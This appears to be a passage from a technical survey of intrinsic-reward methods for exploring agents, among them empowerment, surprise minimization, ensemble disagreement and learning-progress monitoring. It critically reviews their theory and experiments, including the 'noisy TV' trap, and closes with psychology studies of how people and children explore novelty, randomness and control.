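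The agent's own movement also counts toward empowerment. If it can reach any of four places that look different, it has 2 bits of empowerment without touching an object. This may help explain why agents did not learn to control their worlds when Rhinehart and colleagues tested an empowerment method by Zhao and colleagues for comparison. In the room of dots and the 3D room, these agents looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random policy did, but did not stop them. The method also estimates empowerment from an image, which omits anything out of view. Empowerment might still work with a better estimate of the hidden state, but even with a perfect estimate, it would not reward an agent for permanently freezing something it could otherwise have moved.

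### Two policies in one body

Because seeking surprise can trap an agent in front of a noisy television and avoiding surprise can trap it in a dark room, several researchers have tried to combine the two. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) let two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy receives a reward like SMiRL's, based on observations. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward from the following turn, so it learns to leave the agent in situations from which Control has trouble returning to something familiar.

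The mathematical argument for this game assumes that every observation reveals which state the agent is in, although a single state may produce many different observations. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(observations) = average noise within the states visited + H(states visited)

An agent that maximizes the total entropy of its observations spends most of its time watching noise. If one room always looks the same and another shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures, the second room adds 10 bits, and the best policy spends 1,024 of every 1,025 steps there. An agent that minimizes the total stays in the room that never changes.

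In the game, Control ends each turn in one of the quietest states it can reach, which fixes the first term at its minimum. Explore can then raise the entropy only through the second term, by making Control end in different quiet states. Fickinger and colleagues prove that every state of the world then lies within T steps of one that the agent visits, where T is the length of Control's turn. The proof requires that the agent can reach a quietest state from any state in exactly T steps with no risk of failure, and many worlds don't meet this condition.

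Fickinger and colleagues tested the method in small worlds with dark rooms and rooms full of flashing lights. In one world, the adversarial agent visited all four rooms over training, and it visited more rooms per episode than the SMiRL agent or an agent rewarded for novelty by random network distillation. In a world with a switch that stopped the lights, the adversarial and SMiRL agents learned to use it, but the novelty-rewarded agent did not. When they cleared the agent's record of past observations after every round, the adversarial agent used the switch more than the SMiRL agent. They suggest it then had no familiar views to return to, and so had a stronger reason to reduce the noise at once.

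Another world had a noisy room and a dark room with a door between them. Control acted for 32 steps, Explore for the next 32, and Control again for the last 32. Control first learned to walk to the dark room. Explore learned to go back to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control could not return in time. Control then learned to lock the door during its first turn, with the agent inside the dark room. Locking the door in advance shows planning, but it controls only the agent's exposure to the lights, which keep flashing in the noisy room.

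The adversarial agent also scored higher than the alternatives in three of four Atari games and in a *Doom* scenario, without training on the games' scores. Fickinger and colleagues ran six random seeds per method and game but used only the best three, so the results probably overstate every method's performance and show little about its reliability.

### Choosing the direction by trial and error

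Hugessen and colleagues kept a single policy and let it learn whether to seek or avoid surprise. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of a few options works best, sets the agent's reward to either SMiRL's or its negative. After the episode, the bandit receives the feedback

f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|

where H is the entropy of the states in that episode and H_random is the average for a policy that acts at random. A large difference in either direction suggests that the agent has some control over how varied its world is.

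In a maze where nothing moves, a surprise-avoiding agent stands still, which differs little from moving at random. The bandit settled on seeking surprise there, and the agent found the exit. The bandit settled on avoiding surprise in *Tetris* and on a large 32-by-32 map with randomly moving butterflies. The agent learned to survive in *Tetris* and caught more than half of the butterflies on the map.

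On the small butterfly map, however, the bandit chose to seek surprise, and the agent avoided the butterflies. A random policy already catches most of them, so catching the rest changes the entropy little, and avoiding them all changes it about as much. Hugessen and colleagues confirmed this pattern on the large map by varying the number of butterflies. The agent avoided them when there were very many and caught nearly all of them when there were very few. In between, the bandit kept switching objectives.

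The feedback thus rewards an agent for making the world's entropy either lower or higher than a random policy would. If a random policy would already have frozen most of the dots in a room, the agent might make a larger difference by leaving them free. A designer who wants stability therefore cannot rely on this method to produce it. Controlling entropy also does not always help with a task. In simplified versions of *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, agents trained on the game's score had about the same entropy as random ones, so entropy gave the bandit no useful signal about how to play.

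### Information first, then quiet

Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward that should produce both behaviours in turn. For a world that the agent sees in full, it is

model information gain − λ · irreducible noise

where λ is a weight and the noise is the entropy of the next state for someone who knows the laws. By the decomposition of expected surprise, this equals expected surprise minus (1 + λ) times the noise. While the agent is still learning how its world works, the first term can dominate and the agent explores. Once it knows the laws, only the penalty remains, and it should prefer actions with predictable results.

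If λ is 0.5, an agent that knows the laws would earn −0.23 bits per step by watching a visible object in the two-cell example. It would earn zero by freezing the object and −0.5 by stirring it. Making the object switch at every step would also earn zero, so this reward, like certainty, does not penalize predictable change.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested a practical version, PRIME, on the small butterfly map and in a small maze, with the same settings in both. The table gives averages over 15 seeds. The maze column shows the highest share of episodes in which the agent reached the exit, measured over any 20 episodes in a row.

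| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, but so did random network distillation, which is not designed to reduce noise and did better than PRIME in the maze. PRIME's success in the maze also did not last, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar regard this as expected, since an agent without a task has no reason to return to an exit it already knows.

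The butterfly result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. PRIME replaces model information gain with a bonus that shrinks as the agent revisits the same situation, and the number of butterflies still alive is part of what defines a situation. Each catch therefore puts the agent in a less familiar situation, and Furutanpey and Dustdar say this search for novelty drives the catching. PRIME also suspends its noise penalty whenever the agent expects to reach something new soon, which happened in about 70% of training batches on the butterfly map and 94% in the maze. The agent may have caught the butterflies mostly because a world with fewer of them was new to it, and not because that world was calmer.

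## Rewarding knowledge of fixed laws instead of changing states

PRIME used a novelty bonus in place of model information gain, which is the change in an agent's beliefs about the laws of its world. Such substitutes are common because a neural network's beliefs about those laws are hard to compute. Model information gain is still attractive because it runs out once the agent has learned the laws. Once an agent in the room of dots knew how the dots tend to move, it would have no reason to keep watching them or to freeze them.

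### From beliefs about weights to disagreement

A neural network stores what it has learned about the laws in its weights, which often number in the millions. To apply the definition of model information gain directly, the agent would need to keep a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights and update it after every observation.

Houthooft and colleagues built an approximate version in 2016, VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, VIME keeps a simplified distribution over the weights of its world model and rewards the agent for how far each new observation moves that distribution. Updating the distribution takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the reward is available only after the observation, which is too late for planning.

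Mutual information is symmetric, and this offers a way around both problems. The amount an observation is expected to reveal about the laws equals the amount that knowing the laws would improve the prediction of the observation:

Expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(single prediction)

The averages cover every version of the laws that the agent considers possible. Designers usually approximate them with an ensemble, which is a set of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network represents one possible version of the laws, and the formula measures how much their predictions differ.

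Suppose an ensemble has two members. For the coin under the cup, one predicts heads with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9. Their average prediction, 0.7, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Their separate predictions have entropies of 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.73. The difference is 0.15 bits, the same as the model information gain from one toss of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased. If the coin is in fact biased, both members will predict 0.9 after enough tosses. Each toss will still have an expected surprise of 0.47 bits, but the difference will be zero.

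### Agreement about noise takes time

The same thing should happen with the screen of 200 random pixels. The best prediction is one half for every pixel, and training moves every member towards it. Once all the members make that prediction, there is no disagreement left to reward, so the agent gets no reward even though each picture still carries 200 bits of surprise. The predictions of members that output a single best guess should also converge, because the best guess is the average picture.

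*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* proves that information gain fades to zero as data accumulate, provided the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true laws. It also gives a bound on the gain for Gaussian processes, a standard kind of model. If the laws are moderately smooth (a smoothness of 2 in the theorem) and depend on two input variables, the bound shrinks tenfold when the data grow a thousandfold. With 20 input variables, the data must grow a trillionfold for the same reduction. These rates assume that the agent collects data passively, and an agent that chooses its data well may do better. Still, they suggest that a bonus can vanish too slowly to be useful.

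The members may disagree for a while about things that nobody could learn. After only a few random pictures, each network may have fitted different accidental patterns. Many world models also predict the next picture from the current one. On a random screen, the current picture is almost always new, so the members may extrapolate from it differently for a long time. Networks too simple to represent the true laws can also settle on different wrong answers. Conversely, members that train on the same data may all make the same mistake, and the agent then gets no reward for correcting it.

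*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* tested the ensemble formula on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version, the car's movement was noisier at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. While an agent acted at random, the researchers tracked three possible rewards. Prediction error and expected surprise levelled off well above zero, but disagreement fell towards zero.

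They then trained agents that planned ahead with the learned model. With disagreement as the bonus, the agent got out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for expected surprise. When the noise was equally strong everywhere, the counts were 17 and 10. The gap was probably smaller because uniform noise raises the expected surprise of every place equally, so the agent has no particular place to get stuck. Planning mattered as much as the choice of bonus, since agents that used the same two bonuses without planning never solved the uniform-noise version within 1,000 steps.

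### Learning Progress Monitoring

A designer can also leave beliefs about the laws out of the calculation and measure whether the agent's predictions are improving. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a method of this kind, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The error model estimates how large the dynamics model's error would have been in the same situation before its latest update. The reward is

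LPM reward = estimated log error before the update − actual log error now

where "error" means the mean squared error over all the pixels or other parts of the observation.

If an update has cut the error on some transition from 0.2 to 0.1, the agent earns ln 2, or about 0.69, the next time it goes there. On the screen of random pixels, the error per pixel is 0.25 both before and after the update, so the agent earns nothing. Real noise makes some pictures harder to predict than others, so the reward varies around zero. It also varies around zero for a wandering dot once the model has learned how dots move. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one, so a fully predictable transition can keep producing reward while the model refines its prediction.

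Both errors in the formula come from observations that the dynamics model had not yet trained on. Unlike the simpler formula for learning progress, LPM therefore does not reward memorizing a random picture.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also links the reward to model information gain. Under the theorem's assumptions about how errors are distributed,

reward ≥ (model information gain) / c

where c is a positive constant, equal to n/2 for n observations with bell-curve errors. The reward is also zero exactly when the information gain is zero, as long as different sizes of error give the data different probabilities. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that. With c = 1, one experience could have a gain of 1 and a reward of 5, while another had a gain of 2 and a reward of 3. The agent would then prefer the less informative experience.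 The theorem guarantees only that a very informative experience cannot earn a small reward.

The reward in the theorem also differs from the one the agent receives. The theorem averages the old error over all the weights the agent considered possible, whereas the error model averages over recent observations made with one set of weights. The theorem also measures both errors on the data the new model learned from, whereas LPM uses new observations.

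A second theorem is meant to explain why LPM needs an error model instead of just a copy of the old dynamics model. It shows that comparing the new model with a single old one can give a negative reward for informative data. But this can happen only if the old model fits the data better than the new one, which is impossible when the new model is the best possible fit, as the paper recommends. The experiments are therefore better evidence for LPM than the theorems are.

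### LPM with the noise switched on

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. Under LPM, the reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave the random transition a higher reward. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, rewarded the random transition more throughout.

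*Beyond Noisy-TVs* next let agents explore a maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states, using ten random seeds per method. Without noise, the agent rewarded for dissimilar observations did best, visiting 1,276 states. LPM visited about 1,269, a figure inferred from its reported average over all conditions. LPM led with 1,434 states when one wall showed flickering pixels, and with 1,340 when choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited more states with the flickering wall than without it, so these totals evidently vary for reasons other than distraction by noise.

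The researchers also added noise to Mountain Car, in a different way from the experiment described above. They gave the agent an extra control that, whenever set above zero, stopped the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table shows the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent covered, with one standard deviation, over five seeds.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
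|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unlike earlier observations | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Ensemble disagreement was the best method without noise, but it lost a third of its coverage when the researchers added the control. One possible explanation is that the ensemble's members had not yet come to agree about the random numbers, so the numbers still attracted the agent. Another is that the control stops the car, so even an agent that isn't attracted to noise loses time whenever it uses the control by accident. LPM lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble under noise is smaller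 than the spread between its own runs.

In a test on three Atari games, similar photographs of random objects appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. LPM scored best in four of the six combinations of game and noise condition. In *Space Invaders*, its score fell by 3.9% when the photographs were added, while the method that had scored best without them lost its entire score.

### Paying for each gap in knowledge once

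Ensemble disagreement also has a weakness unrelated to noise. Some agents learn by imagining short sequences of steps in their world model, and disagreement rewards each imagined step separately. Such an agent can plan to walk back and forth along one unfamiliar corridor and expect full reward for each pass, although the second pass would teach it less than the first.

Information gain itself does not double-count in this way. For the coin that may be fair or biased, the first toss is expected to give 0.15 bits about the type of coin, and the second only 0.12 bits, because part of what it would show is already known from the first. *CIG* (for "conditional information gain") builds this discount into an ensemble reward:

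reward = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap)

The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already account for. Suppose the noise level is 0.1 and two places each have a disagreement of 1. The first visit to either place gives a reward of log 1.1, or about 0.10. If the members' disagreement about the second place is unrelated to their disagreement about the first, visiting the second place next also gives 0.10. Returning to the first place instead gives log 0.19, or about −1.66, because the overlap of 0.91 is subtracted from 1.1.

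The agent estimates a single noise level for the whole world from its average prediction errors. This estimate cannot lower the reward for a particular noisy wall, so the method still depends on its ensemble members agreeing about noise.

The ensemble has five members, so if the agent only had to find out which one was right, it could gain at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and a single detailed observation might supply all of it. The researchers therefore measure how far apart the members' predictions are at each step, which lets all 15 steps of an imagined sequence contribute to the reward. However, this means the reward is no longer a strict bound on information gain.

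They tested the method on twelve tasks, five of which had a noisy TV that the agent could operate. In two gridworlds, the floor changed to random colours whenever the agent used the "drop" action, and in a third, a coloured orb changed in the same way. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the walls changed colour when one of the robot's controls passed a threshold. In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the middle one changed the robot arm's appearance.

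In the three noisy gridworlds, only agents with *CIG*'s reward or plain ensemble disagreement still solved the tasks regularly, and those with *CIG*'s reward did so more often. Agents with the other five rewards hardly ever succeeded. One of those five multiplied ensemble disagreement by a novelty bonus, so an ensemble does not protect an agent if another part of its reward still responds to noise.

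*CIG* describes both ensemble methods as "immune to the distractor by construction", but the robot maze results only partly support this. *CIG*'s agent explored the maze nearly as much with noise as without it, while the agent with plain disagreement explored less. In the noisy button puzzle, the agent with the multiplied reward did best, and the researchers cannot explain why. Over all twelve tasks, with five seeds each, *CIG*'s reward had a better than 79% chance of beating any given rival on a task picked at random. Much of that advantage comes from avoiding repetition in tasks without noise.

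### World models that learn without retraining

All of these methods retrain networks while the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues instead use an in-context learner, a sequence model trained beforehand on records from many different worlds. In a new world, it predicts what comes next from the record so far. Its predictions improve as the record grows, even though its weights stay fixed.

One way to measure what an observation taught such a model is to delete it from the record and compare the later predictions with and without it, as in the reward described earlier. Another is to compare the probability the model gave the result beforehand with the probability it would now give the same result if the agent repeated the action. When each result depends only on the action and the fixed laws, on average the first measure is never above the true model information gain and the second is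 never below it.

For the coin, the true value is 0.15 bits. The first measure gives only 0.03 bits if one more toss follows, but rises towards 0.15 as more tosses follow. The second measure gives 0.24 bits.

This works because one coin toss helps predict another only through what it reveals about the coin. In other worlds, such as a room with a wandering dot, the next state depends partly on the present one and partly on chance. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for such worlds, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals model information gain in every case.

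Their experiments cover only the favourable case. In the first, an agent chose where to measure an unknown function on a plane where noisy and quiet areas alternated like a checkerboard. The researchers ranked 1,000 random sequences of measurements by each reward. Measurements in the top tenth for surprise clustered in the noisy squares, while those in the top tenth for the deletion measure were mostly in the quiet ones. An agent trained on surprise learned less about the function than one that measured at random. Agents trained on either of the other two measures did as well as an agent trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate.

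The other experiments used two games with hidden rules. In *Mastermind*, the agent guesses a secret code of coloured pegs and is told how many are right. In the noisy version, the game replaced every peg of one colour with a random one before scoring the guess. In *Alchemy*, the agent works out how potions transform stones, and in the noisy version one kind of stone always turned into something random. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the other rewards, but in both noisy games it did worse than choosing at random.

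### An alarm and a display

An agent that could compute information gain perfectly might still not end up with the best knowledge. Viteri and colleagues study this with the machine described earlier, whose alarm rings once or never. They assume that the agent knows all the possible worlds and maximizes its reward exactly, so estimation problems don't arise.

The agent's first action is irreversible. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off for good. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent can never learn this from the machine. From then on, the agent's observations alternate between the display and the alarm, and it hears the alarm either way. The two choices therefore differ only in whether the agent learns about the alarm early and whether the display works.

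The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first check, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. This belief has an entropy of 2 bits.

An agent rewarded for surprise chooses to play. The first observation has an expected surprise of 2 bits under either choice. If the agent inspects, 1 bit comes from the answer about the alarm and 1 bit from a random colour. If it plays, both bits are random. Each later look at a working display adds 1 bit, because the agent knows which digit its button will produce but not which colour. A display that is off adds nothing. Over 50 looks at the display and 50 checks of the alarm, the playing agent expects about 54 bits of surprise and the inspecting agent about 3. Discounting later rewards doesn't make inspection the better choice, since playing has at least as much expected surprise at every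 step.

An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays, but it does so because the buttons let it choose between two digits. This choice is worth 1 bit of empowerment each time the agent looks at a working display. The agent cannot influence the alarm or a display that is off, so playing gives an average of half a bit per step in the long run and inspecting gives nothing. By playing, the agent gives up the answer about the alarm. A bonus for rarely seen observations also leads the agent to play if it collects the bonus for at least 64 steps.

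For model information gain, only the alarm matters. With the agent's initial probabilities, the expected information so far is:

| Checks of the alarm so far | After inspecting | After choosing to play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| 3 | 1.88 bits | 1.59 bits |
| 5 | 1.97 bits | 1.87 bits |
| 10 | 1.999 bits | 1.993 bits |

The inspecting agent is ahead at every point. If later rewards count even slightly less than earlier ones, its total reward is higher, so an agent that maximizes discounted information gain will choose to inspect.

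However, the lead shrinks with every check, and both totals approach 2 bits, the entire initial uncertainty. Without discounting, every policy earns exactly 2 bits over an endless run, even one that never inspects, so an agent that maximizes this total has no reason to prefer inspection.

### Whether the tie matters

Viteri and colleagues regard the tie as a failure of the undiscounted reward because of how they compare knowledge. One policy is at least as good as another if, given enough time, its record can be used to simulate whatever the other policy would have seen, to any desired accuracy and in every possible world. An inspecting agent's record passes this test because it contains the answer and the alarm's history, and anyone who knows the odds can simulate the display's random colours.

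The record of a playing agent fails the test because, after any number of silent checks, an alarm that never rings looks the same as one that will ring later. Any method of answering from the record must answer the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

After ten silent checks, the playing agent gives a probability of only 1 in 1,025 that the alarm will still ring. If the alarm is going to ring at the twentieth check, the agent is almost certain of the wrong answer. But the agent initially gave that outcome a probability of about one in two million, so the mistake hardly affects its average uncertainty.

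The disagreement therefore arises because information gain averages over worlds according to the agent's initial belief, while Viteri and colleagues require accuracy in every world, including the worst case. Someone who trusts the initial belief can accept the tie, at least if it doesn't matter how soon the agent learns the answer. But a person who chose that belief for convenience, or for whom a late alarm would be a disaster, has a reason to want the inspection.

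### With finitely many worlds

The conflict disappears if the list of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy whose knowledge is strictly better than another's by their standard also has higher undiscounted information gain. No available policy is therefore strictly better than one that maximizes this gain. If some policies are at least as good as every other, those are exactly the policies that maximize it.

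The proof depends on there being a least probable world. If that world has a probability of 1/8, an average error of 1% means the error in any single world is at most 8%, so driving the average to zero also drives the worst case to zero. An infinite list has no least probable world, so it has no such limit. Suppose the alarm could ring only at one of the first ten checks, or never. Both choices would still earn the same total, but the tie would be correct, because the playing agent would learn from ten checks everything it could have learned by inspection.

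The theorem does not cover discounted rewards. Suppose an agent must choose once between getting 3 bits of information now and getting 4 bits, including the same 3, three steps later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the 4 bits are worth only 2.92 bits now, so the agent takes the 3. Discounting leads to the worse choice here, although it led to the better one in the alarm example.

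An agent's choices also depend on how its reward measures a change in belief. Viteri and colleagues compare a source that reveals four random bits at once with one that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. An agent rewarded for information gain gets 4 bits from the first source and 3 from the second. An agent rewarded for the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities gets 1.875 from the first source and 3 from the second, 1 for each bit, so it chooses the second source and learns less.

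The theorem also does not guarantee that some policy can learn everything. If a machine holds two unknown bits and shows only the one the agent asks for first, the agent cannot learn both. No reward can change that, though a reward can determine which bit the agent asks for.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for infinite lists of worlds and directly penalizes a policy for every kind of experience that its record cannot simulate. No algorithm can compute this score in general, so they tested simplified versions on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds. The version that minimized the average simulation error beat a reward based on squared changes in belief on 18 problems, tied on two and lost on two. However, they designed that comparison after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with criteria fixed in advance, their approach never beat the same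 reward.

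## What draws people to unpredictable events

Unlike the designer of an artificial agent, psychologists who study human curiosity don't know in advance which reward their subjects are seeking. To infer it, they record what people choose, fit several artificial agents with different rewards to those choices, and see which agent predicts them best. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, with a task that includes something like a noisy TV, to find out whether it attracts people and, if so, whether the attraction wears off.

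### A random region of fifty pictures

Each participant saw one picture at a time, with three grey disks below it, and clicked a disk to move to another. Of the 61 pictures, three were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps from which people had to go back to the start of the path. Someone who knew the way could reach the goal in six clicks or fewer.

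The other 50 pictures formed the random region, which contained no goal. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture in this region. From there, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random picture. Every participant visited the region at least once, because the first disk they clicked at the fourth picture became the one that led there.

Participants knew there were three goals, but the path almost always ended at the same one, and the researchers drew its value at random for each person. After finding it, people whose goal was worth 2 francs could hope for a better one, while those whose goal was worth 4 francs had nothing to gain by searching further.

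In a world without chance, rewards for novelty, surprise and information gain would all help an agent find the goal. The random region separates them. Novelty measures how rare a picture has been so far:

Novelty = −log₂(share of all visits that went to this picture)

Surprise also depends on what the person expected to see next. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen whose fridge has been taken away for repair. To someone who knew the fridge would be gone, the kitchen looks unfamiliar but is not surprising.

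Suppose a participant has made 400 clicks, half of them in the random region. They have seen each of its 50 pictures about 4 times, and each of the 8 pictures on the path and in the traps about 25 times. A random picture then has a novelty of 6.6 bits, compared with 4 bits for one of the others. These figures would be the same after 4,000 clicks if the participant kept dividing their time equally, so a novelty seeker has a lasting reason to return. A surprise seeker does too, because each click on a random disk yields about 5.6 bits of surprise (log₂ 50), while a disk with a known result yields none. Model information gain, the change in beliefs about where each disk leads, fades with experience, so an ideal information seeker should lose interest.

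Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test state information gain, the reward that kept the 2021 agent watching the dots. But in their task it would equal surprise, because participants can tell exactly where they are from each picture.

The contrast between the rewards is less sharp in a short experiment. The region has 100 disks with random results, and the path has one more. The fitted models count each disk's results separately, so trying every random disk three times would take about 300 clicks and would still give them little information about each one. Only a learner that generalized from a few disks to the whole region would lose interest quickly.

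### Persistent visits

Sixty-three people took part, and the analysis covers 57 of them. In the first round, before anyone had found a goal, the share of time participants spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about the same amount. This suggests that people were not just clicking at random.

In the four later rounds, participants who had found a less valuable goal searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. Both correlations with the goal's value were about −0.5. The 21 people with the 2-franc goal showed no clear decline in searching from round to round, though the evidence for this is modest (the data were 3.7 times as probable without a trend as with one). Some of the 17 people with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, although they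 already had the best reward.

The 2-franc group had reason to keep searching, because they knew better goals existed but had not been told where. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing was rational, but argue that the group spent too much of the search in the random region. The 4-franc group's visits to that region are better evidence that the pictures themselves were attractive, though the group lost only time by making extra clicks.

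The analysis may understate that attraction. The researchers excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later rounds, because they thought these four were probably not paying attention. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal. But people who found the random pictures especially absorbing would also have searched for that long.

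Participants might also have wandered into the region because they were lost. To check this, the researchers gave them printed pictures at the end and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The printed set included one picture from the random region, and 28% correctly linked it to the fourth picture on the path. Half of these people had never made that jump, so they had apparently worked out how the region was connected. Nobody linked the fourth picture to a picture that had not appeared in the task.

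Most participants therefore knew how to get to the goal. The drawings are weaker evidence of whether they had concluded that the region held only random jumps, which an information seeker would need to know in order to leave.

### Why novelty fits best

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to the participants' clicks. Three combined the monetary reward with an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it initially assigned high values to untried actions. They fitted each model to data from two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest.

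Novelty was by far the most probable model for the majority of participants, followed by information gain, and the ranking was the same in all three reward groups. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to the human data on 43 summary measures, such as the share of time in the random region. The comparison can distinguish these models, since the same procedure always identified the right reward for 60 simulated participants whose reward was known.

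That does not prove novelty is the cause. The models with an intrinsic reward have 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them more as tools for summarizing data than as theories of the mind. The surprise and information-gain models also approximately reproduced several of the main patterns. Since each model had at most one intrinsic reward, the comparison cannot rule out that people combine several.

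A plausible reason for people to rely on novelty is that it takes little computation, as *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, a January 2025 preprint of the paper, points out. A person only has to track how often they have seen each thing, whereas information gain requires a model of how the world works and a record of how that model changes.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues, from the same research group, had already found evidence that people seek novelty in a world without a random region. Twelve participants searched for a goal among ten other pictures, each with four disks to click. They first found it after 118 clicks on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. The pictures near the goal were the ones they had seen least, so seeking novelty led them towards it. After five rounds, the researchers secretly swapped two pictures. Novelty explained where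 participants explored, while surprise helped to explain how quickly they adjusted to the swap. In this account, people revise what they have learned when they are surprised, but they do not seek surprise for its own sake.

### New things and mere noise

Other evidence suggests that people prefer situations in which they are learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 participants guessed where cartoon characters hiding behind a hedge would reappear. After each guess, they saw the answer and could switch to another of the three characters. They earned nothing for a correct guess. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a fairly stable centre, another's were tightly grouped around a centre that often moved, and the third was in between.

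Participants tended to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress was associated with a roughly 12% lower rate of switching. When they did switch, one standard deviation more novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected learning progress, though the effect of novelty weakened over time. Participants did not get better at predicting the widely scattered character, and they liked it least.

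The measure of learning progress is crude. It subtracts the latest prediction error from the one before, so a lucky guess after an unlucky one counts as progress. Some people may have stayed because they had just guessed well, even if they had learned nothing. Poli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 64 games, in which novelty and difficulty predicted what adults played next but their own reports of their progress did not.

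The two tasks offered different kinds of randomness, which may explain why people kept returning to it in one and disliked it in the other. The random region kept showing pictures that people had rarely seen, whereas the scattered character was always the same and only its position was unpredictable. A novelty seeker would like the first and soon tire of the second, while a surprise seeker would like both. Modirshanechi and colleagues make a related point by comparing their task to switching channels or scrolling through videos on social media, rather than to staring at a grey flicker.

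The role of learning is less settled. Poli and colleagues found that learning matters alongside novelty, but Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test a model that combines the two. The participants in that second study were also looking for money, which may change how people explore. A random region with only three pictures would be a useful test, because each click would still yield about 1.6 bits of surprise but the pictures would soon become familiar.

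### When people can choose control

Participants in the picture task could enter or leave the random region, but they could not make it predictable. The experiment therefore shows that people may keep watching something random, but it does not show that they would prefer watching it to controlling it.

Babies seem to enjoy control. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used a ribbon to tie a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Three-month-olds learned to kick to make the mobile move, and in a recent version they alternated between kicking and lying still, as if to check that the movement depended on them. In a similar experiment from 1972, babies smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

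Yiu and colleagues then compared control with randomness directly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. One always made a star of the same size, one made a star whose size matched the slot the original went into, and one made a star of random size. Participants chose which machine to keep for work (making new things) and which to keep for play.

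| Machine | Adults, work | Adults, play | Children, work | Children, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 18% | 21% | 31% | 34% |
| Size depends on the slot | 75% | 59% | 49% | 31% |
| Random size | 7% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

(Some of these percentages follow from the paper's test statistics. They also show that the 66.7% it prints for adults who kept the random machine for work should be 6.7%.)

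Adults clearly preferred the machine that gave them both variety and control, though more of them chose the random one for play than for work. When choosing for play, children split almost evenly among the machines. This could mean children at play enjoy randomness as much as control, or that many of them answered more or less at random. The random machine, like the scattered character, was unpredictable but produced nothing new, since it made only three sizes.

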